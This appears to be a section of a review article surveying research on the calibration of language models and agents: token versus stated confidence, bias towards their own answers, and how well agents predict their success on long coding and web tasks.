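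Nobody had trained these models' token probabilities to be calibrated, so their calibration needs an explanation. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer one. Pretraining penalises a model by −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose a model gives 70% to its preferred answer on a class of questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. If each question has two possible answers, the average penalty is

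$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696.$$

Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the loss to about 0.673. A miscalibrated model can therefore be improved by a simple adjustment, and Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They then assume, with only partial proofs, that pretraining finds the improvements that are easy to learn.

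To make the correction, a model must estimate, before it writes its first word, how likely it is to end up at each answer. It can plausibly do this when asked for a capital city, but probably not when the answer takes a long calculation. The theory therefore predicts that pretrained models will be calibrated when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration in models that reason at length first or have been trained with rewards. More than 650 experiments, on models of up to 72 billion parameters, broadly fitted this pattern. Pretrained models that reasoned through school maths problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but a good part of their attempts reached a different one. Unlike Kadavath and colleagues, Nakkiran and colleagues found that calibration hardly depended on model size when pretrained models answered directly.

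### After training on human feedback

The chat models that most people use are trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This changes what a token probability means. Suppose option A is right on 60% of a set of two-option questions. A model that answers A with probability 60% is right on 52% of them (0.6² + 0.4²), while a model that always answers A is right on 60%. If people prefer right answers, the training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although A is still wrong on 40% of the questions.

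Kadavath and colleagues saw this in a brief test of models trained on feedback. Raising the temperature to 2.5, which flattens the model's probabilities, was enough to largely correct it. With two options, that change turns a probability of 95% into about 76%. They warned that more intensive training might do damage that this kind of adjustment could not undo.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) instead tested asking models to state their confidence as a number. The researchers gave five chat models up to 1,000 questions from each of three sets (trivia, science exams and TruthfulQA). Token probabilities were not available for the commercial models, so the researchers estimated the probability of an answer from ten samples. They compared this estimate with the confidence the models stated, either for one guess or for the best of several. The table gives the ECE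 for the two OpenAI models.

| Model and questions | Answer probability | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, trivia | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| GPT-3.5, science | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-3.5, TruthfulQA | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, trivia | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, science | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

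The paper's main finding is that stated confidence often cuts the ECE by about half. Outside trivia, though, most of that gain came from asking for several guesses. Asking for one guess cut the ECE by only 8% to 21% on science questions and TruthfulQA, while asking for four cut it by 47% to 75% across the whole table. Tian and colleagues took the idea of asking for several guesses from a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident after considering how they might be wrong.

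The result did not hold for every model. On science questions, Claude 1's stated confidence for a single guess was worse calibrated than its answer probability, with an ECE of 0.265 compared with 0.216. For Claude 1 and Llama-2-70B-Chat, stated confidence also ranked answers less well than answer probability did on trivia and science questions. All three question sets tested short factual answers, so it remained unknown whether the result would hold with reasoning.

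### Where the stated number comes from

The stated number could still be a summary of the token probabilities, corrected in some way before the model outputs it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) investigates this by examining the internals of Google's Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained a trivia question and the model's answer, followed by a line break and a request for a confidence class, ending in a colon. The model might compute its confidence at the colon, where it has to produce the rating, or at the line break, before the request, and retrieve the result later.

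The evidence favoured retrieval. The researchers took a question and answer that the model had rated with high confidence, and replaced the activations at the line break with those from a question with a low rating. The confidence rating fell, although the question and answer had not changed. The reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence answer. Preventing the colon from drawing directly on the question and answer made little difference.

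Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Stated confidence therefore reflects information that these measures miss. However, it predicted correctness less well than the answer's average token log-probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

### The own-answer effect

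Kadavath and colleagues noted that a purely pretrained model has no explicit way of telling its own words from someone else's. A chat model does, because the chat format marks each turn as the user's or the model's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested whether this affects confidence.

One study tested six models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Each model had a pretrained version and a version tuned to follow instructions. Based on token probabilities, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.06 for the pretrained versions, 0.19 for the tuned versions without the chat format, and 0.22 for the tuned versions with it, so most of the increase came from the tuning.

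In the main experiment, they showed a tuned model a question with one of its four options as the answer. The answer appeared either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, and the model rated how likely the answer was to be right. They repeated this for all four options, so the model's turn often contained an answer it would not have chosen. The model rated the same answer higher when it appeared in the model's own turn than in the user's message, by an average of 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high".

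Only one option can be right, so the four ratings should add up to 100%. They totaled 198% to 315%, depending on the method, when the answers appeared as the model's own, and 135% to 243% when the answers appeared as the user's.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats an answer in its own turn as one given for good reason. In ordinary use this assumption is sensible, since a model's answers are right more often than options picked at random. In this experiment three quarters of the answers were wrong by design, so the MMLU figures probably exaggerate the harm. But the effect also appeared on maths word problems without listed options, where the models' ratings were 10 to 20 points higher for answers presented as their own. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed gaps of 8 to 22 points on MMLU.

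One small flaw in the comparison is that the percentage version of the prompt asked about "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other, so the wording may explain part of that gap. Whatever the cause, a user can get better-calibrated confidence by pasting the model's answer into a new message and asking how likely it is to be right. This lowered the average ECE on MMLU by 0.10 to 0.26.

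### Models that reason first

Reinforcement learning has trained reasoning models to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Mei and colleagues asked four of these models, all released between December 2024 and February 2025, to state their confidence on five sets of questions. Stated confidence was mostly above 85%. This looked like good calibration on two older sets, where the models were right more than 90% of the time. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4, no model reached 40% accuracy, and the same high confidence produced large calibration errors. For three of the four models, the expected calibration error (ECE) on a set followed almost directly from the accuracy, as expected when confidence barely changes with difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best calibrated of the four, adjusted its confidence more.

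More reasoning improved calibration when it led to many more right answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, moving from low to high reasoning effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and the ECE rose much more. Mei and colleagues also looked at the questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. On these, extra reasoning raised the ECE of OpenAI's o3-mini by 7 points and Claude's by 2. The level of the ECE means little here, since any confidence counts as an error when every answer is wrong, but the increase is informative because reasoning that produced real information should have lowered confidence in wrong answers.

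Asking a model in a fresh session to find flaws in its earlier reasoning had mixed effects. For the splash piece, this lowered the model's confidence in "1961" from 75% to 20%. The procedure improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude more overconfident. On one chemistry question, Claude's confidence in a wrong answer rose from 90% to 95% after it looked for flaws.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion and credits "slow thinking", in which a model tries alternatives, checks its work and backtracks. The two papers are compatible, because a reasoning model can state its confidence better than a model that answers immediately and still be overconfident on hard questions.

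Results for more recent models are more mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Brier scores ranged from 0.103, for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to 0.367 for the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was severely overconfident. Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Some questions asked about things only someone present could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. On these questions, the better models tended to report 25% confidence, the value for a blind guess among four options, although they were right far more often.

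A constant forecast again gives the Brier scores a baseline. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so reporting 82.7% confidence on every question would have scored 0.143. It scored 0.103, an improvement of 0.040. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, was right 70.5% of the time and scored 0.105, an improvement of 0.103 over the 0.208 that a constant report would have scored. The two Brier scores are nearly equal, but the volunteer's confidence added more than twice as much information about which answers were right.

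### What inflates the number

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) searched for the parts of a network that raise stated confidence. The researchers worked mainly with two small chat models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which answered a factual question and then rated their confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced each wrong answer with the right one and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. They then measured how strongly the model favoured high ratings, such as 85 and 90, over low ones, such as 10 and 15, just before it wrote the number.

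Zhao and colleagues kept the cases in which the model was confident in a wrong answer and its confidence dropped sharply when the correct answer was put in its place. They compared the model's activations in the two versions to find which connections accounted for the difference. In the Qwen model, 3,000 of about 528,000 connections accounted for most of it, and cutting them removed about three quarters of the bias towards high confidence ratings. The components involved were mostly in the middle and late layers, and largely the same ones were involved on all three sets of questions. They responded to the answer the model had committed to, mostly regardless of whether it was right. The researchers conclude that these components may add a default bias towards high confidence.

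They then weakened the effect of the ten most important components while each model rated its answers. On PopQA, a set of questions about more and less famous subjects, the Qwen model's ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111 and the Llama model's from 0.570 to 0.020. ECE fell less on MMLU.

Llama's ECE of 0.020 makes the result look better than it is. A slightly weaker setting had a higher ECE, 0.063, but a better Brier score, 0.146 compared with 0.161. Since the stronger intervention improved calibration, its worse Brier score must have come from poorer discrimination between right and wrong answers, which means it removed some of the information about which answers were right.

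This mechanism can coexist with the one Kumaran and colleagues found. A stated confidence score could combine a real evaluation of the answer with a largely unrelated upward bias, which would explain why such scores can rank answers fairly well and still be far too high. This remains a guess because the two studies used different models. Zhao and colleagues also examined only tuned models, so they could not determine whether tuning created the bias or strengthened an existing one.

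### What "calibrated" refers to

"The model is calibrated" can refer to its token probabilities, the numbers it states or the tone of its prose. A model can be better calibrated on one of these than on another. GPT-3.5's stated numbers were better calibrated than its answer probabilities. In the experiments by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, token probabilities were better calibrated than stated numbers. The pretrained models had an average ECE of 0.10 for P(True) and 0.39 for stated percentages, and the tuned models in chat format had 0.29 and 0.61. The experiments also differed in their models and in which answers the models had to rate, so neither result is a general rule.

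The difference in calibration between token probabilities and stated confidence can also depend on the language of the question. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), seven models answered exam questions in English and in African languages. The two measures were about equally well calibrated in English, but in the African languages the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.429 for token probabilities and 0.561 for stated confidence.

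A model's wording may give no clue to whether an answer is right, even when its stated confidence does. Kumaran and colleagues found no words such as "maybe" or "probably" in Gemma's trivia answers, yet the confidence classes that the model gave when asked separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

When a model puts its confidence into words, the reader still has to know what probability each phrase stands for. Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 choose from phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely". When they gave each phrase the probability that 123 people in a survey had attached to it, the expected calibration error (ECE) on TruthfulQA was 0.241. The error fell to 0.082 when they instead based each phrase's probability on how often GPT-4 had been right when using it on other questions.

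## Can agents predict or recognise their own success on long tasks?

A trivia question gives a model one thing to get right. Fixing a bug can take an agent dozens of steps of reading files, editing code and running commands, and a mistake at any step may spoil the result. Kaddour and colleagues extended P(IK), the probability that a model knows an answer, to this kind of work. They call the new quantity P(IS), where IS stands for "I succeed":

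$$P(\text{IS}) = \Pr(\text{an agent built on model } M \text{ succeeds at task } t \mid I).$$

*I* is the information available when the agent is asked for an estimate, such as the task description, the record of half a run, or the finished patch (the changes made to the code). The definition refers to *an* agent built on the same model, so the instance that gives the estimate need not be the one that does the work.

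Long runs are harder to judge partly because small errors in estimating the chance of success at each step compound. Suppose a task takes 50 independent steps, all of which must go right. With a 99% chance of success at each step, the agent completes the task 61% of the time. With 98%, it does so only 36% of the time, so an estimate that is one point too high per step is about 24 points too high for the whole run. Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, which raises their chances above these figures, but a good forecast then has to allow for how often they will do so.

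Nakkiran and colleagues proposed a theory of calibration for single questions. It gives little reason to expect calibration on long tasks, because a model can hardly predict a patch that depends on files the agent has not yet opened.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains agents on the outcomes of their runs to improve their estimates of their own success, but most studies have simply asked models for a number.

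### Before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues randomly picked 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of substantial changes to real software projects that average 107 lines of code across about four files. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted them in runs of up to about 15 minutes. For each run, a fresh instance of the same model, which had not done the work, estimated the chance of success. The experiment therefore measures how well a model can assess work done by another instance of itself, which is slightly different from an agent's report about itself.

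The judge's information depended on when the researchers asked. Before the work, it had the task description and could read the project's files and history. During the work, it had the record of the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it had the finished patch and could read the changed code. It could never run code or change files.

The table gives the mean estimate and then the AUROC. The last column comes from a prompt that told the judge to look for bugs.

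| Model (actual success) | Before the work | Finished patch | Finished patch, bug search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | 70% / 0.62 | 73% / 0.58 | 61% / 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | 99% / 0.53 | 77% / 0.51 | 62% / 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | 64% / 0.64 | 61% / 0.55 | 47% / 0.64 |

Every estimate was far too high on average. The individual errors were also mostly overestimates. Across models and methods, 62% of the predictions for failed tasks gave at least a 70% chance of success, while only 11% of the predictions for solved tasks gave less than a 30% chance.

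In all nine cases, the judges' unadjusted estimates scored worse than a constant forecast of the same model's pass rate. The constant forecasts would have given Brier scores (lower is better) between 0.17 and 0.23, while the judges' scores in these three conditions ranged from 0.26 to 0.77.

Asking several models did not help much either. Before the work began, all three models' estimates of success fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these unanimous predictions were right. The models agreed so often because they nearly always predicted success.

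Surprisingly, judges ranked tasks slightly better before the work than when they could see the finished patch. The difference was 0.04 for GPT, 0.02 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude, none of which is statistically significant. Claude's 95% interval, for example, runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 afterwards. Kaddour and colleagues find it suggestive that all three differences favour the judgements made before the work. But if the true differences were zero, that would still happen by chance about one time in eight, and somewhat more often if the results are correlated because all three models worked on the same tasks. The safer conclusion is that seeing the patch did not noticeably help.

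One case illustrates how a patch might mislead a judge. The task was to support a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before the agent started, the judge gave it a 45% chance of success and said the main risk was that the agent might not know the exact name of an internal setting. After seeing the patch, the judge found the logic sound and gave an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

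Agents' mid-run estimates of their chance of success fell as the run went on. GPT's average fell from 67% at the first checkpoint to 47% at the last, and Claude's fell from 58% to 17%, below its actual success rate of 27%. The drop made the averages more realistic, at least for GPT, but the average for successful runs generally stayed within five points of the average for failed runs. Claude's estimates fell slightly more on runs that succeeded (46 points) than on runs that failed (38). Only Gemini's estimates became better at separating successes from failures, with AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

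Claude's average estimate was thus 17% when the judge saw three quarters of a run and 61% when it saw the final patch. The share of successful runs was the same in both cases, so nothing in the last quarter could justify such a jump on average. The format of the evidence and the wording of the question seem to have affected the estimate more than the quality of the work did. For instance, the mid-run prompt asked the judge to consider signs of confusion.

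### Does looking for bugs add information?

The ordinary review prompt asked whether the patch was correct. The bug-finding prompt told the judge to look for problems first, such as unusual inputs the code would mishandle, and then estimate the chance of success. The bug-finding prompt lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, but raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

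On a task from the Open Library project, the agent had to make a search return an additional identifier. Its patch added the identifier to the list of fields to fetch, but it failed. The ordinary reviewer had given this plausible one-line change an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer gave it 25%, after reading further and noticing that a later function would drop the field from the response.

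That is real information, but a prompt can also improve calibration without adding any, by lowering every inflated estimate by the same amount. Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell on passing and failing patches to tell these effects apart.

The bug search lowered GPT's estimates by 11 points on passing patches and 12 on failing ones, so it made the model more pessimistic but no better at telling them apart. Recalibration, a correction fitted on past outcomes, reduced the ECE of GPT's ordinary reviews to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search, though changing every estimate to about 35% would do as well. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more on failing patches than on passing ones, by 18 points against 5 for Gemini and 16 against 8 for Claude. A search that found real faults would produce this pattern, but it could still be chance (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09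 for Claude). A hundred tasks, of which Gemini solved only 22, are too few to tell.

Combining the estimates made before and after the work shows the same conflict between calibration and ranking. Taking the lower estimate reduced GPT's ECE to 0.32, while taking the higher one gave GPT the best AUROC of any method (0.68) but also the worst overconfidence (44 points).

### A price for being wrong

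In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their own success. Their simplest experiment used 1,140 short Python problems. They asked each model whether it could solve each problem, and warned it that a later failure would have serious consequences. All the models, from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, predicted more successes than they achieved, though most were better than chance at telling which problems they would solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

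The next experiment tested whether experiencing failure would correct the estimates. A model received nine offers in a row, each to solve one Python problem. It earned $1 for a correct solution, lost $1 for an incorrect one, and neither earned nor lost money if it declined. Earlier offers, solutions and results stayed in its context, and the prompt urged it to learn from them.

The researchers arranged the problems so that each had an even chance of being solvable. They used 271 problems that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, with slight changes for two models released later. From these they built 512 sequences, covering every possible order of solvable and unsolvable problems. Accepting or declining every problem therefore broke even on average, while a model with perfect foresight would have earned 50 cents per offer.

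Every model stayed overconfident to the end, with an average forecast above 50%. GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to decline some offers, and its profits rose. By the fifth offer, it was accepting about half of them. Its AUROC did not improve, so it had not become better at spotting problems it could solve. It had some ability to rank them from the start, but a model can't profit from that ability if it accepts nearly every offer.

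Barkan and colleagues also tested whether the models' choices were rational given their forecasts. A rational agent should accept an offer whenever its forecast is above some threshold, which may depend on how much it has already earned. The researchers fitted a threshold for each model at each level of earnings, and these thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. Poor results therefore came mainly from inflated forecasts rather than from how the models acted on them.

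The thresholds also imply an attitude to risk. Let *u*(*w*) be the utility of having earned *w* dollars. At a threshold of *p*, accepting and declining are equally good:

$$p\,u(w+1) + (1-p)\,u(w-1) = u(w), \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{u(w+1)-u(w)}{u(w)-u(w-1)} = \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

With a threshold of 75%, the ratio is one third, which means that a dollar gained counts for a third as much as a dollar lost. All the models were risk-averse in this sense. Utility also rose with earnings for every model, but the calculation gives this result for any threshold between 0 and 100%, because the ratio is always positive. The researchers took the result as a further sign of rationality, but the evidence for rational choice is the consistency of the thresholds.

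A model that accepts offers only when its forecast is above 75% may be risk-averse, or it may be discounting its own inflated forecasts. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate fell much further than its forecasts did, so its experience of failure may have influenced its decisions more than its stated forecasts. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that a stated forecast may differ from whatever guides the model's decisions.

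### Asking the agent at every step

For long tasks, Barkan and colleagues used 499 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark related to SWE-bench Pro but easier. Ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, worked on them with up to 70 tool calls per problem. The agent estimated its chance of success after every call and again after submitting. In the prompt, the researchers told the agent that its score depended on the accuracy of these estimates, not on solving the task.

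All ten models were overconfident. Only GPT-4o, the weakest, became substantially less overconfident as it worked, while the Claude Sonnet models became more so. For only four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off), the final estimate distinguished successes from failures significantly better than the estimate made after the first tool call. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

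The Sonnet models' discrimination rose early in the run and then fell. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve, which raised the AUROC. It rose more slowly on tasks they would fail, but by the later steps the gap had narrowed enough to bring the AUROC below its starting value. For several Sonnet models, the AUROC partly recovered when they reflected on the submitted work.

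This is the opposite of the SWE-bench Pro result, where Claude's confidence fell during the run. In that experiment a fresh instance judged a record of work it hadn't done, whereas here the agent judged its own work in progress. That difference may explain the reversal, but the experiments also used different Claude models, tasks and prompts.

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for agents that research questions on the web. Five open-weight models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, attempted each question in three sets eight times and stated their confidence at every step. Their confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85, better than any measure based on token probabilities.

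The same kind of report was nearly useless partway through the run, with an average AUROC of about 0.60 at the halfway point and still below 0.70 at the 90% point. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction. In one run, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched first for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters who had taught a laureate. Its confidence in these lines of search, which it later dropped, fell from 70% to 55%. It found the right man only when it combined the clues, and its confidence then rose to 95%.

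Changes of direction are common. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, 87% of runs contained at least one, and the average was 8.5 per run. Confidence hardly correlated with the outcome in the five steps before the last change (below 0.15), but correlated moderately five steps after it (0.3 to 0.5). The pattern held within groups of questions of similar difficulty. It supports the explanation, but steps after the last change also come later in the run, when an agent has more evidence.

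Confidence was far too high even at the last step. In the calibration test, it averaged 77% at the halfway point and 65% at the end, while only 31% of the runs succeeded. The ECE was 0.46 at the halfway point and 0.34 at the end, almost exactly the gap between average confidence and the success rate. As in the invented example of the 100-task agent, this means confidence was too high at practically every level, including the low ones.

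Users who took the confidence figures literally would therefore be badly misled, but they could use the figures well if they had kept a log of past figures and outcomes. On average across models and question sets, 95% of runs that ended with confidence below 80% had failed, and these runs made up nearly half of all failures. Of the runs with confidence below 80% at the halfway point, only 68% failed, compared with 62% of all runs. Accordingly, restarting runs that ended with low confidence gave more correct answers for the same number of steps than interrupting runs midway to reconsider.

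Midway reports were more informative on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. For the three models tested, the AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78 at the halfway point and between 0.79 and 0.87 at the end. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because commands change files, which commits the agent to an approach, whereas a web search can be abandoned without consequences. Consistent with this, agents changed direction less often on these tasks.

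These final figures are far above the 0.51 to 0.58 that ordinary reviews achieved on SWE-bench Pro, most plausibly because more evidence was available. An agent at a terminal has run its code and seen the errors, and an agent researching a question can check a candidate answer against every clue. The SWE-bench Pro judge could only read a patch that looked reasonable and predict how it would do on tests it could not see.

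A confidence score can also reach a high AUROC on long runs because it tracks their length. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* scored runs on simulated household tasks by multiplying the confidence values from all the steps. One such score, for an agent built on GPT-5.1, reached an AUROC of 0.91. Replacing the agent's confidence values with random numbers gave 0.92, and run length alone gave 0.96. Failed runs were longer, and multiplying more fractions gives a smaller product, so the score had measured run length. Using only the confidence at the last step avoids this artefact, because it involves no multiplication.

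### Has overconfidence shrunk?

The models in the SWE-bench experiments are no longer the newest. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) tested GLM-5.2, a strong open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, and two small models with 9 billion each. The terminal tasks came from OpenThoughts-TBLite, which has 100 tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 that are harder on average. Each model read a task's description, without access to the computer, and estimated its chance of success. The researchers averaged five estimates per task and compared the average with the results of up to 32 attempts.

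| Model | TBLite: actual success | TBLite: overconfidence | Terminal-Bench 2.1: actual success | Terminal-Bench 2.1: overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 to 15 points, compared with 35 to 77 points for the three models in the February study before they started work. Much of this difference comes from the tasks. A model that succeeds 73% of the time can be overconfident by at most 27 points, whereas one that succeeds 22% of the time can be overconfident by up to 78. The best systems on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard now pass 87.4% of the tasks, so they would be overconfident by less than 13 points even if they predicted success every time.

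Comparing predicted and actual failures adjusts for this. GLM-5.2 predicted that it would fail about 14% of the TBLite tasks and failed 27%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it predicted about 23% and failed 38%. Before starting work on SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.2-Codex predicted that it would fail 30% of the tasks and failed 65%, while Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 36% and failed 73%. All of these models predicted roughly half of their actual failures, though GLM-5.2 did slightly better on the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, at 60%. Overconfidence has clearly shrunk in percentage points, mainly because agents succeed more often. There is only weak evidence that they have become better at predicting their failures, and it comes from a single large model whose estimates used less information than those in the earlier study.

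GLM-5.2's forecasts on TBLite were much better than those of the small models, with a Brier score of 0.21 against 0.30 and 0.40. But they were no better than a constant forecast of its 73% pass rate, which would have scored about 0.20.

GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success on a task about adding token authentication to a network service. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. The predictions seem to reflect how manageable the task sounds rather than what each model can do, but the researchers chose this case as an illustration and it may not be typical.

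Suvarna and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognise success afterwards. Each model read the logs of Qwen3.5-9B's 32 attempts at a task and scored them, and the researchers selected the attempt with the highest score. On TBLite, a random choice would have been a successful attempt 42% of the time, and a perfect judge's choice 85%. Qwen3.5-9B reached 54% when it judged its own attempts, Tmax-9B 55% and GLM-5.2 65%. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B had succeeded in only one of its 32 attempts but rated 31 of them as successes.

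GLM-5.2, the larger model, was the better judge, but it closed only about half the gap between random and perfect choice. It closed 74% of the gap when judging its own attempts on TBLite. The small models gained little from judging their own work.

### Confidence in a group

Agents working in a group might catch one another's mistakes. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) had groups of three to seven agents discuss questions in finance, medicine, ethics and other fields, along with some coding problems. The agents used open-weight models of 3 to 120 billion parameters. In most settings, each agent gave an answer and a confidence score, read the others' answers, scores and explanations, and then revised its own, for up to five rounds.

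Confidence rose by 5.5 points, to an average of 93%, in discussions that ended with the right answer, and by 10.5 points, to an average of 89%, in those that ended with a wrong one. Subtracting these gains gives starting values of about 88% and 79%, so the discussions narrowed the gap from roughly nine points to four. This made confidence less useful to a user trying to tell right answers from wrong ones.

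Confidence may have risen more in discussions that ended in a wrong answer partly because it started lower, at 79%, and had more room to grow. But if the agents had learned from one another, they should have become less confident in wrong answers, and on average they became more confident. Agents that switched to a new answer also gained confidence, by about 11 points when the group ended up right and 7 when it ended up wrong. The agents apparently treated agreement as evidence even when they had merely followed one another. Most of the questions had short answers, so the result may not apply to teams of agents that divide up a long task.

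### Why the estimates are too high

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished patch acts as an anchor. The reviewer starts from something that looks coherent and checks whether it makes sense instead of asking how hard the task was. The qutebrowser case fits this account, and so does the benefit of searching for bugs. But anchoring cannot explain why estimates are so high, because they were equally inflated before the models saw a patch. Showing the patch raised GPT's average estimate by only three points and lowered Claude's by three and Gemini's by 22. If anchoring matters, it is because it makes good and bad patches look alike.

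Another possible explanation is that models are committed to their own actions. In the chat experiments by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, models rated an answer higher when it appeared in their own turn. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found the same with code. Models wrote patches for SWE-bench problems and then rated how likely they were to be correct. The ratings separated working patches from broken ones with an AUROC of 0.99 when the patch appeared in a new conversation, 0.92 when it appeared in the model's own previous turn, and 0.89 when the model rated the patch in the same turn in which it wrote it. The ratings of broken patches rose most. The effect was weaker for patches that another model had written.

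The AUROC of 0.99 is so much higher than any on SWE-bench Pro that the working and broken patches must have been unusually easy to tell apart. The comparison between conditions is still informative because the patches were the same in each, and it gives a practical reason to have a fresh instance review an agent's work.

Just telling a model that it had written the code had little effect in these experiments. By contrast, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, all rated texts labelled as their own higher than texts labelled as another's. The effect of a label may depend on what the model is judging.

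Commitment could explain why the Sonnet agents grew more confident in failing runs, but not why fresh judges and models that have yet to start are overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues checked for favouritism on 25 tasks by having GPT and Gemini judge each other's patches. On average, GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both judges rated GPT's patches higher, which matches GPT's higher success rate over the full 100 tasks, but all four averages were much too high.

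The choice of benchmark accounts for another part of the gap. Researchers prefer tasks that current models often fail, because easy tasks no longer distinguish between models. An agent that reports 75% confidence on every task would be well calibrated on tasks it completes 75% of the time, but 40 points overconfident on a benchmark where it completes 35%. An agent predicting its success from a task description cannot fully correct for this selection unless it knows how the tasks were chosen.

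But models do lower their forecasts when tasks are harder. Between TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, Tmax-9B's success rate fell by 24 points and its average forecast by nearly as much, so its overconfidence grew only slightly. It was already overconfident by 22 points on TBLite, where it succeeded more than half the time. In the contract game, the pass rate was 50%, the prompt warned that some problems were very hard, and the models saw their own failures, yet their forecasts stayed too high. A low pass rate makes the tendency to forecast too high more visible, but the strength of that tendency varies between models. On the same SWE-bench Pro tasks, Gemini's average forecast was 99% and Claude's was 64%, although their success rates differed by only five points.

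## How do external systems score an agent's confidence, and when do their scores fail?

The simplest kind of external scoring is recalibration, which corrects an agent's estimates using a log of past outcomes and leaves the agent unchanged. Most more complex kinds include it.

The agent that attempted 100 tasks passed half of the 60 on which it stated 90% confidence and 30% of the 40 on which it stated 60%. A user who reads every 90% as 50% and every 60% as 30% lowers the ECE from 0.36 to 0 and the Brier score from 0.366 to 0.234. The AUROC stays at 0.60 because the correction doesn't change how the runs rank. The correction uses only the agent's pass rate at each confidence level, so it doesn't help the user tell which half of the 60 runs now marked 50% passed.

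The ECE of 0 overstates how well the correction works, because the same 100 tasks were used to set the rule and to test it. A pass rate of 50% measured on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so the corrected numbers would probably be several points off on the next 100 tasks, even if the agent and the kind of tasks stayed the same. Researchers therefore fit the rule on some runs and test it on others.

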